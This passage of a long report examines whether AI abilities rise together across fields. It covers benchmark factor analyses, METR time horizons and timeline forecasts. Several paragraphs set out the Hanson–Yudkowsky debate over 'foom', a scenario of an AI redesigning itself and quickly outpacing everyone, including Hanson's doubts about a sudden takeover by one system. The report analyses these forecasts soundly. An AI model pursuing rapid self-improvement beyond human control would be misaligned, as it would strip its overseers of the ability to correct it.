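The language model clearly contributes a lot. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used small models, needed millions of samples and typically changed 10 to 20 lines of code. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and changes hundreds of lines, and Novikov and colleagues report that it improves further with a better model. The independent-program baseline also succeeds without evolutionary search, which suggests that much of the skill is in the model.

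How experts set up the problem can matter even more. Gideoni and colleagues tested this on the uncertainty inequality, where the aim is to make a bound as low as possible. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines had lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that it covered a wider class of functions and was easier to optimise. With the same $20 budget, both baselines and ShinkaEvolve reached 0.3482, a further improvement of about 0.0039, compared with 0.0002 from searching within the old formulation.

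Advice in the prompt also affects results. ShinkaEvolve found its developers' best known circle-packing result in all three runs when the prompt included expert hints about the problem, and in one of three when the prompt was minimal.

AlphaEvolve has also relied on human expertise. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions. For *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a project on computing with encrypted data, people had to provide expert instructions, example code and an evaluator.

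The evidence is weakest for the search algorithm. Some selection is essential because most of a model's suggestions won't be improvements, but elaborate methods of choosing which programs to develop often add little. They may matter more on problems where each solution builds on the last, such as the sphere problem.

Credit can't be divided neatly between the model and the evaluator, because the model supplies the ideas and the evaluator is needed to separate the good ones from the bad. But the general model has taken over work that specialists used to do for each problem. AlphaTensor needed its own network, millions of practice puzzles and a week of training, whereas AlphaEvolve needed a starting program and a way to score it. For problems that meet the conditions, the general route therefore requires less engineering, though users still need to know the field well enough to ask the right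 question.

The route also avoids the general model's main disadvantage, its running cost. Once written, the program runs without the model, so the extra cost s in the break-even condition falls to almost nothing. Goldfeder and colleagues could fairly reply that the finished program is a specialist.

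## Whether abilities rise together in people and in AI models

When a company improves a general-purpose model, the model's scores usually rise in many fields at once. One explanation is that a single underlying ability drives them all. If so, progress in mathematics should predict progress in cybersecurity well. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether such an ability explains human test scores.

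### Spearman's general factor

In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Researchers usually measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together in a perfectly straight line. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50.

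Researchers summarise this pattern by extracting a general factor. A simple way is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from person to person. Suppose three tests, A, B and C, all correlate at 0.6, and the researcher scales each score to have a variance of 1, for a total of 3. The tests are interchangeable, so the best weights are equal. With squared weights that add up to 1, the sum is (A + B + C)/√3, and its variance is

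(1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.6)/3 = 2.2.

This is the first eigenvalue of the table of correlations. Dividing it by 3 gives 73%, the share of the variance that one number per person captures. The next step is to extract further components, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Here there are two more, with eigenvalues of 0.4 each.

The percentage depends partly on the method and the number of tests. Twelve tests that all correlate at 0.6 would give 63%. Factor analysis, a related method that excludes variation specific to each test, would give 60% for the general factor.

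In human studies, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in test scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that this factor predicts educational attainment and job performance, and that general factors from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. Few psychologists doubt that people's abilities rise together, but they disagree about why.

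### Explanations without a general ability

Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the pattern can arise in a mind with no general ability. Suppose a mind has 1,000 small, independent elements, each varying in strength from person to person, and each test draws on 600 of them at random. Two tests will then share about 360 elements, and their scores will correlate at 360/600, or 0.6. Three such tests would give the same eigenvalue as before, about 2.2.

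Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in 2006. In their model, abilities start out independent, but growth in one promotes growth in others. A child who reads well learns more words, for example, and knowing more words makes reading easier. By adulthood the abilities correlate, although they never had a common source.

According to Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016), every test requires several mental processes, and many tests require the same few, such as controlling attention and keeping information in mind. A person who is weak in one of these processes therefore does worse on all the tests that require it. In this theory, the general factor summarises the overlap and doesn't cause anything. Krakauer points out that all three theories accept the statistical pattern but reject the idea that a single capacity produces it.

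The general factor also describes only differences between people, so an ability that everyone had to the same degree would contribute nothing to it, however important it was. Nearly all children learn to speak, for example, but the correlations reflect only how much better some do it than others. Spearman's finding therefore can't settle the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis, which is about how much people as a species can learn. People could be very general learners and hardly differ from one another, or they could have only a few narrow skills that are all correlated.

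### General factors in AI models

Researchers can apply the same methods to AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac collected results for 3,862 language models in March 2024 and removed similar ones, leaving 591. The correlations between 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, well above the human figure. Part of the difference comes from the tests. None of them covered spatial ability, and because models don't get tired, they can answer thousands of questions, which makes their scores more reliable. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63.

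Ilić and Gignac had expected four groups of abilities like those in people, but that structure didn't fit the data. Beyond the general factor, they found one group that combined knowledge and reading. They leave open whether the models have something like intelligence or only achievement, meaning what they learned in training.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 models that had only been pretrained. Within each family of models, the general component rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute. Families differed in how much ability they got from a given amount of compute.

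Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a similar analysis of newer benchmarks. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It had positive weights for agentic tasks, in which a model operates software over many steps, and negative weights for vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, which fits Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on agentic coding.

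In 2026, Krakauer analysed 19 models that had all been scored on the same five benchmarks. His second component separates step-by-step execution, such as school arithmetic and short programs, from harder reasoning in science and competition mathematics. He also argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models appeared. On four benchmarks, its share of the variation in scores fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024. But the later group contains only four models, whose scores can vary in at most three independent directions, so the 64% figure is very weak evidence of a decline.

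Krakauer's evidence of trade-offs between skills has a similar weakness. After he removes the general factor, 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks are negative, and the average is −0.24. But an average of around −0.25 is almost guaranteed when five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the general factor, because each model's leftover scores must then add up to about zero.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a larger sample of 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. Zhu asked whether the four benchmarks, out of 12, that imitate paid work or the use of software tools measure something separate. These four formed a group only when Zhu extracted three factors, but the standard test supported just one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor. Both papers used scores from Artificial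 Analysis, so they don't independently confirm each other.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the general dimension | What the next dimension captures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | Knowledge and reading |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% | Mathematics and code |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those created since 2023 | about 50% | Agentic tasks, against vision and mathematics |
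| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | Execution, against reasoning |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share | Paid work and tool use (tentative) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | None found |

The percentages come from different methods and can't be compared closely. All the studies found a large general dimension, but their findings differ on what the other dimensions are and how many there are. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found only one.

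### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Benchmarks soon become too easy to separate the best models, and two models from different years have often taken none of the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

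score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b controls how sharply scores rise as capability increases. Suppose a model has a capability of 2 and every benchmark has an α_b of 2. The model should score 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 2, 88% on one of difficulty 1 and 12% on one of difficulty 3. Two models that have no benchmark in common can still be placed on one scale if other models share benchmarks with both.

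Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Adding the same constant to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does stretching the scale and reducing α to match, so the units are arbitrary. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 needn't be the same increase in ability as going from 115 to 130. The index can rank models, but a steady rise in it doesn't prove ability is growing steadily.

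The formula assumes that one number describes a model. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case" and that they chose it for simplicity. The formula still accounts for 81% of the variation, on average, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, but its errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted at repairing software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a benchmark of geography and images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics.

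### Compute, overlapping tests and developers' aims

Scores could rise together even if no ability carried over from one field to another. Suppose three companies each sell a chess program, a Go program and a shogi program, none of which can play the other games. The company with the most computers will probably have the best program for every game, so scores in the three games will correlate strongly across companies. Newer AI models usually have more compute and more training data of every kind, which could produce a general factor in the same way.

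*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) concludes that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for model size. According to Zhu, adjusting for size lowered the average correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48. Frontier companies rarely disclose their models' sizes, so later researchers adjusted for release date instead. This lowered the general dimension's share from 90% to 77% in Krakauer's data and from 74.5% to 59.6% in Zhu's, though Zhu's sample is too small to rule out a true drop of zero.

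Most of the pattern remains after the adjustments, but this is hard to interpret. A real general ability that grew over time would also correlate with release date, so adjusting for date removes part of what the researcher wants to measure. Adjusting for date also doesn't remove the difference in compute between a large and a small model released in the same month.

Overlap between benchmarks raises the correlations too. Ilić and Gignac's three measures of specialist knowledge correlated at 0.98 to 0.99, but all three came from one collection of multiple-choice questions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* concludes more generally that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. Kearns adds that some models have seen test questions during training. A model trained on the answers to several benchmarks will score higher on all of them without any gain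 in ability.

The developers' aims are the hardest confound to remove. Epoch AI contrasts two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch AI regards the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

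Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't trained for, and checking whether the results follow general ability. Chess comes close to such a test, though some models may have trained on it. In the ratings described earlier, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct ranked far above the much newer GPT-5.5, which fits the contingent world better.

### Time horizons in different fields

Benchmark percentages can't show whether a model is further ahead in one field than in another, because a score of 60% may be easy to reach on one test and hard on another. METR's time horizon uses skilled people's working time as a common unit, as AISI's measure for cybersecurity does. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. If h is the horizon and t is the length of a task, METR's model of the chance of success is

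σ(β × log₂(h/t)).

METR found an average β of about 0.6 on its software tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon should then complete about 80% of 24-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. The formula has the same form as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of task length as the measure of difficulty.

METR (2026) calculated that the horizon on software and research tasks doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. It rose from less than four minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon refers to work that would take eight hours for a newcomer who lacks an experienced employee's knowledge of the job. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ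 by several orders of magnitude.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to nine benchmarks. For the best models of the time, horizons in software, mathematics contests and science questions were between 50 and just over 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. At one doubling every four months, closing a gap that size takes about two years, which is roughly METR's estimate of how far these skills lagged behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled more slowly, about every 20 months.

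These estimates are rough because several benchmarks had no timings from people, and some published only an overall score, so METR had to assume a value for β. The gap in computer use may also be due more to poor clicking than to poor thinking, since one benchmark's developers traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR didn't calculate a horizon for questions about videos because longer videos were barely harder.

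Some contrasts within computer work were just as large. Epoch AI noted that people completed about 73% of one set of simple computer tasks, taking a median of 112 seconds per task, while the best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%. The same generation of models could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

### Uneven ability profiles

Popular benchmarks leave out some human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tried to cover them by adapting tests from human psychology in ten areas. Each area is worth 10 points, and a well-educated adult would score 100.

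| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Seven of the ten scores rose, by 1 to 7 points, and three didn't change. Neither model could store what it learned in one conversation and use it later. Correlation studies can't detect a weakness like this, because scores have no variance when every model gets zero. For the same reason, Spearman's data couldn't have shown a skill that all people shared equally.

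The total also depends on weighting the areas equally. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with no long-term memory could lose only 10 points, although people might hesitate to call it generally intelligent. The profile is therefore more informative than the total. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing systems with a sample of people on each of ten faculties, but the profiles it shows are hypothetical.

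A gap in a model's ability profile can close quickly, and its size can depend on the scaffold. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system in small game-like environments without telling it the rules. People can solve all of them. The best frontier model scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard scaffold, which is used for every company's models.

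On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a scaffold that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the text it can draw on while working. The model was the same, so the 37-point difference came from the software around it. Much of the apparent weakness in learning new rules may have been trouble keeping track of earlier moves. But the rapid rise is weaker evidence about general learning than it seems, because the benchmark was well known and developers had good reason to work on it.

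### How well one field predicts another

Epoch AI has calculated how closely model rankings on different benchmarks correlate. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.68 means that the better of two models in one field is also the better in another about three times out of four, compared with half the time by chance. Epoch AI warns that including models from many years raises these correlations, so performance in one field should be a less reliable predictor of performance in another for two models released in the same month.

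Zhu tested prediction more directly by hiding one benchmark at a time and estimating its scores from the others. For the four benchmarks of paid work and tool use, release date and other basic facts about the model explained 46% of the variation in scores. The model's average score on the other benchmarks explained 77%, and a set of three factors explained 81%. Most of the useful information was therefore in the average, and the small advantage of three factors disappeared when Zhu used a different type of statistical method. The test was fairly easy, because the benchmarks used to predict each of these four included the other three.

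Ruan and colleagues made a harder prediction, estimating GPT-4's performance on agentic tasks from weaker models' scores on simple benchmarks. Their estimates were accurate, and programming skill contributed most to them. This supports using programming ability to predict cybersecurity ability, which draws on many of the same skills.

Ability in one field is a much less reliable predictor of ability in another when the second field needs different data or a different kind of feedback. For example, GPT-6 Astra's gains in hacking didn't extend to the protein-prediction task mentioned earlier. Better scores in mathematics are also poor evidence of how well a model can drive or remember last week's conversation.

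Even where the prediction works, it doesn't show that training in one field improves performance in the other, since both scores will also rise if a company trains a model on both fields.

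## How the disagreement changes forecasts

Two forecasters might each give AI a 50% chance of beating the best human experts by a certain date in each of five fields: mathematics, cybersecurity, chemistry, medicine and investing. Asking them about one field at a time would not reveal any disagreement between them.

The first forecaster thinks each field needs its own breakthroughs, so the five outcomes are as independent as coin tosses. The chance that AI wins in all five is then (1/2)^5, or about 3%, and the chance that it wins in at least one is about 97%. The second forecaster thinks one general advance will decide all five outcomes. If the advance arrives in time, AI wins in every field, and otherwise AI wins in none, so the chance of winning all five and the chance of winning at least one are both 50%.

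Most people's views lie between these two. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a general advance that brings success in every field. Without that advance, each field still has a 2/7 chance of succeeding on its own, which keeps the total chance for each field at 50%.

| Assumption | All five fields | At least one field | Cybersecurity, if AI has won in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fields | 3% | 97% | 50% |
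| Some chance of a general advance | 30% | 87% | 71% |
| One advance decides everything | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The correlations between benchmark scores in the previous section can't show which row is right, because they compare models, while these forecasts are about dates. Even if scores in two fields were perfectly correlated, AI could pass the human experts in one field ten years before it passed them in the other.

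### Many small insights or a few large ones

In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began arguing about "foom", Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI system improves its own design and becomes far more capable than anything else within weeks or even hours. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. Much of the argument was about how far progress carries over from one field to another and from one developer to another.

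Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the improvements secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real attempt he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962, Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was right about a great deal, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that, besides a few key insights, most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

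Hanson thinks minds work in the same way. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reprints a list of Hanson's reasons for doubting a sudden takeover by one system. One is that many distinct modules of the brain seem to contribute to each task, which is close to Thomson's explanation of correlated test scores.

Yudkowsky thought a small number of discoveries about the design of minds would matter much more than accumulated detail. The retrospective *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his estimate of "about ten" missing insights, or perhaps only one or two. His main evidence, like Soares's, was how much more people can do than chimpanzees. He also doubted that anyone could easily build a machine with human-like ability in biological research alone. He thought this work requires so many abilities that a machine able to do it could learn many other jobs too.

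Yudkowsky's view implies that progress in different fields is highly correlated, while Hanson's implies a low correlation. They also disagreed about whether one developer could pull far ahead of the others. If general intelligence requires only a few insights, the first team to find them could do so, whereas thousands of small insights would probably spread through the economy.

### What each made of AlphaGo Zero

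AlphaGo Zero revived the argument in 2017. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted it as evidence for his side because DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, which was supposed to be hard for a machine to replace, and got a stronger program. DeepMind had also pulled far ahead of everyone else with a simpler design, rather than by buying parts from many specialised companies. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having beaten a professional to being so strong that the contest no longer interested anyone. Yudkowsky himself had lost money betting against such fast progress. He acknowledged that AlphaGo wasn't a general AI, but he thought that if progress were slow and specific to each field, even narrow AI shouldn't have developed this way.

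Hanson replied that no one had disputed fast progress in a narrow field. Computer science already had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more. He expected that tasks across the economy would still need complicated combinations of such tools, and that managing the complexity would be the hard part. So he thought one new tool, however good, was little evidence of how soon a single system could do everything.

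In the discussion below Hanson's reply, a reader who leaned towards Hanson named two findings that would move him towards Yudkowsky: a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson agreed that this was the most relevant kind of evidence.

The second finding has partly come true. Frontier language models have become capable in many more fields while keeping the same basic network, the transformer. But the rest of the work, including the choice of training data, the reinforcement learning and the software around the model, has become much more complicated. People will therefore see a win for Yudkowsky only if they count the network and leave out the rest of this work.

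### Hanson on lumpy progress

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, contains his fullest later statement. He asks how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large steps. He points to research papers, where the most cited receive only a modest share of citations in every field, and to railway locomotives, whose speed and efficiency improved fairly smoothly. He expects AI progress to be similar.

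Lumpiness matters for forecasts even if the average date stays the same. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving next year is about 0.5%, which Hanson agrees would be high enough to justify preparing now. If it instead needs 1,000 small steps that take an average of 0.2 years each, the random variations mostly cancel. The total time would then usually be within about 12 years of the average, and the chance of it arriving next year would be practically zero.

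Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He distrusted the estimate of 40 or 50 years that researchers tend to give when asked about AI in general. He preferred to ask how far their own speciality had come in the past 20 years, because people who have worked on a hard problem for that long know how much of it remains.

This estimate now looks much too long. By 2026, general-purpose models had beaten every human team at the leading university programming contest, solved open problems in mathematics and broken into hardened computer networks. That is far more than someone who trusted Hanson's estimate would have expected within seven years, though it doesn't prove that AI will soon do every job. Most innovations may be small, as Hanson argued, but he may have underestimated how quickly they would add up.

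### The score so far

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective published soon after GPT-4's release, gives a point to whichever man's view would have made later events less surprising, and it puts Hanson slightly ahead. The table lists each prediction as Yudkowsky would have put it, along with what later evidence suggests.

| Prediction | Verdict in the retrospective | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|
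| Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, won't lead to AI | Yudkowsky | Unchanged |
| AI will come before computer copies of human brains | Yudkowsky, by a little | Yudkowsky, more clearly |
| AI systems won't easily share what they have learned | Hanson | Mostly Hanson |
| Improvements in one AI project won't help others much | Hanson | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Mostly Hanson |
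| Human knowledge matters little beside the right design | Unclear, leaning towards Hanson | Mixed |
| A few large insights will be enough | Hanson | Hanson on the number of insights, Yudkowsky on breadth |

Readers disputed the third verdict at once. One commented that two language models can't exchange their internal knowledge and can only train on each other's outputs. That's a fair description, but training on outputs has turned out to be very effective. NVIDIA trained its programming-contest systems on solutions written by other companies' models, and SimpleFold learned mostly from structures that AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold had predicted.

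Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. Nobody has come close to doing this, and frontier model developers now spend billions of dollars on computing. Algorithms have mattered too. DeepSeek turned an ordinary language model into a strong reasoner with a comparatively tiny amount of extra training, but it needed the large model to start with.

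The evidence about human knowledge is less favourable to Hanson than the retrospective suggests. The retrospective states that AI systems for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 both needed human games to get started. DeepMind's StarCraft system did, but OpenAI's Dota 2 system began with random play, although engineers designed its rewards and scripted some of its choices. Reasoning models trained with rewards now also learn methods that no person demonstrated to them. But nearly all of these models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which AlphaGo Zero did not.

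The retrospective criticizes Yudkowsky most for claiming, years after the debate, that he had expected simple designs to work across many fields. It reports finding no clear statement of this in the book. Whoever predicted it, events have differed most from Hanson's view in how broadly such designs work. One reader commented that Yudkowsky did better on short timelines and very general designs, and Hanson on the importance of computing, heavy investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. That seems a better summary than a single overall score.

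The two men's successes are compatible because small insights needn't be specific to one field. A slightly better training method or cleaner data can improve a general-purpose model at mathematics, programming and medicine at once. Progress can then be smooth, as Hanson expected, and still highly correlated between fields.

### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered a third picture, based on how companies make AI. Their research and development consists of tasks that produce systems that perform services, such as translating text or recognising images. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can also automate the tasks involved in making AI. New services would then appear faster and faster until they covered nearly everything people want done.

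Drexler called this comprehensive AI services (CAIS). In slides from a talk that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), he wrote, "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". The collection of services, which includes developing new services, is generally intelligent as a whole, so no single system in it has to be.

His report separates learning from competence. A general learning algorithm would make it possible to learn any skill, but it wouldn't supply the time, data and computing needed to learn them all. He also separates the process of developing a system from the finished product. A translation service might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but still only translate. A company that makes self-driving cars can combine the experience of its whole fleet, millions of miles a day, to improve the software in every car.

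In Drexler's view, progress in different fields can be highly correlated even if every product is narrow, because all the fields depend on the same development process. When that process speeds up, new services appear sooner in every field. AlphaEvolve is a small example of a shared process that produces a separate program for each problem.

### One expensive model, cheaply adapted

Readers of Drexler's report could easily imagine companies training a separate model from scratch for each job, starting with the easiest. In a later argument, developers instead adapt one large general model to each job at low cost.

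Suppose training a system from scratch for each job costs $1 trillion. Companies would automate the most profitable job first, then save up for the next, so automation would spread slowly. Now suppose a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each job costs $1 billion. The first job would still cost $1 trillion to automate, but each later one would cost only $1 billion. Automating 100 jobs would cost $100 trillion with separate systems and about $1.1 trillion with the general model. This is an extreme case of the break-even condition. Almost no jobs would be automated until somebody could afford the general model, and then nearly all of them would be automated in one large lump, which Hanson thought unlikely.

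The step may not be so sudden, because models become general by degrees. The same argument includes a guess that a model able to automate almost everything would need 5 to 10 orders of magnitude more training compute than one barely general enough to automate a few valuable jobs. If training compute grew fivefold every year, an increase of that size would take about 7 to 14 years. That would be fast by the standards of economic history, but most of the change would be publicly visible as it happened.

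The cost of adapting a model also varies widely between fields. Adaptation can be almost free in fields like programming, where software can check the answers. To adapt a model for its own use, a hospital has to supply private records and then test the system on its patients, and a robot needs hardware. So even a single general model would probably bring automation in several smaller steps, as adaptation became cheap in one group of fields after another.

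Drexler wrote in 2023 that he hadn't expected one technology to provide so many different services. He still thought his framework applied, because developers specialise general models for each use through fine-tuning and prompts, and because running a smaller specialised model is cheaper.

### What current forecasters assume

The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to automate programming first. It forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, defined as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a median date of mid-2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Eli Lifland. Both forecasters had moved their dates about a year and a half earlier over three months, mainly because programming agents had improved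 faster than they expected.

In August, AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates and added a simpler method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo thinks AI now doubles their speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowdown.

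The project's later milestone is an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In its forecast, automated programmers speed up AI research, AI systems then learn to choose good experiments as well as run them, and the faster research produces models that are better at everything else. The project doesn't assume that skill at programming turns directly into skill at law or medicine. The correlation between fields comes from AI research, much as it does in Drexler's picture. The forecasters also infer one skill from another. For example, Brendan Halstead treated early evidence that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts at judging research ideas as a sign that expert-level programming is nearer too.

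The forecast dates depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check yet. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing one parameter in an earlier version of the project's model could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter determines whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. METR's simpler model makes a strong assumption about transfer by treating programming and research judgement as a single skill.

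In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton expect economic change to take decades. They accept that AI methods are becoming more general and that each advance reduces the work needed to apply a computer to a new task. But they think people often misread Sutton's bitter lesson as a claim about products. A social network's recommendation system uses general learning methods but still needs a vast amount of ordinary code written for its business. Even with a better model, companies and regulators have to learn to use each application safely, especially in fields such as medicine. In this view, a general advance could improve test scores in every field at once but reach hospitals and banks at very different times.

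LeCun expects even less transfer from current systems. In September 2026, according to Alliancy, he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he's right, their success in mathematics and programming is little evidence of how well they will do in fields that require an understanding of the physical world. He expects that understanding to come from other kinds of models. His claim is about which method will work, so a forecaster can't get a date from it without also guessing how soon someone will find a better method.

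The longest timelines come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The survey's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed.

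| Forecast | What has to happen | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2030 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| METR's simpler model | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Institute's experts | AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
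| Institute's superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

These forecasts conflict less than they appear to. The AI Futures Project's milestone concerns one occupation at a few companies, whereas the panel's requires success in every non-physical occupation, so it can't be reached until AI succeeds in the slowest one. Suppose there are 100 occupations, each with a 95% chance of being automated by some year. The chance that all of them are automated by then is 0.6% if they are independent, but 95% if they all depend on the same advance. Someone could therefore expect an Automated Coder in 2028 and still think 2050 reasonable for the panel's definition, if they thought some occupations would take much longer to automate.

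### How much warning a narrow success gives

Suppose the date in the opening example is ten years away and each field's annual chance of success stays constant. If the fields are independent, the first success comes after about three years on average, and the last about 30 years after that. People would have decades to learn from the early cases. If one general advance brings success in every field, all the fields succeed at the same time, and there are no early cases to warn people.

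Hanson told AI Impacts that he expects concrete signs of trouble before it's too late to act, so he sees little value in preparing far ahead. He compared such preparation to asking people in the year 1000 to prevent nuclear war. His advice is sensible if AI overtakes humans in one field at a time, but it would be dangerous if AI overtook them in many fields at once.

A specialist system's success is weak evidence that AI will soon succeed in other fields. AlphaFold 2's victory in 2020, for example, was no reason to expect AI hackers soon. A general-purpose model's success is stronger evidence, particularly for fields with similar data and feedback. OpenAI's general-purpose models beat every human team at the ICPC in September 2025. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model skilled at hacking, seven months later, and the first widely accepted AI solution to an open mathematical problem came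 the month after that. The ICPC result was a useful warning of these advances, but it came only seven to eight months ahead. Success at programming also didn't carry over to every field, since the best language models still play chess at the level of a good club player.

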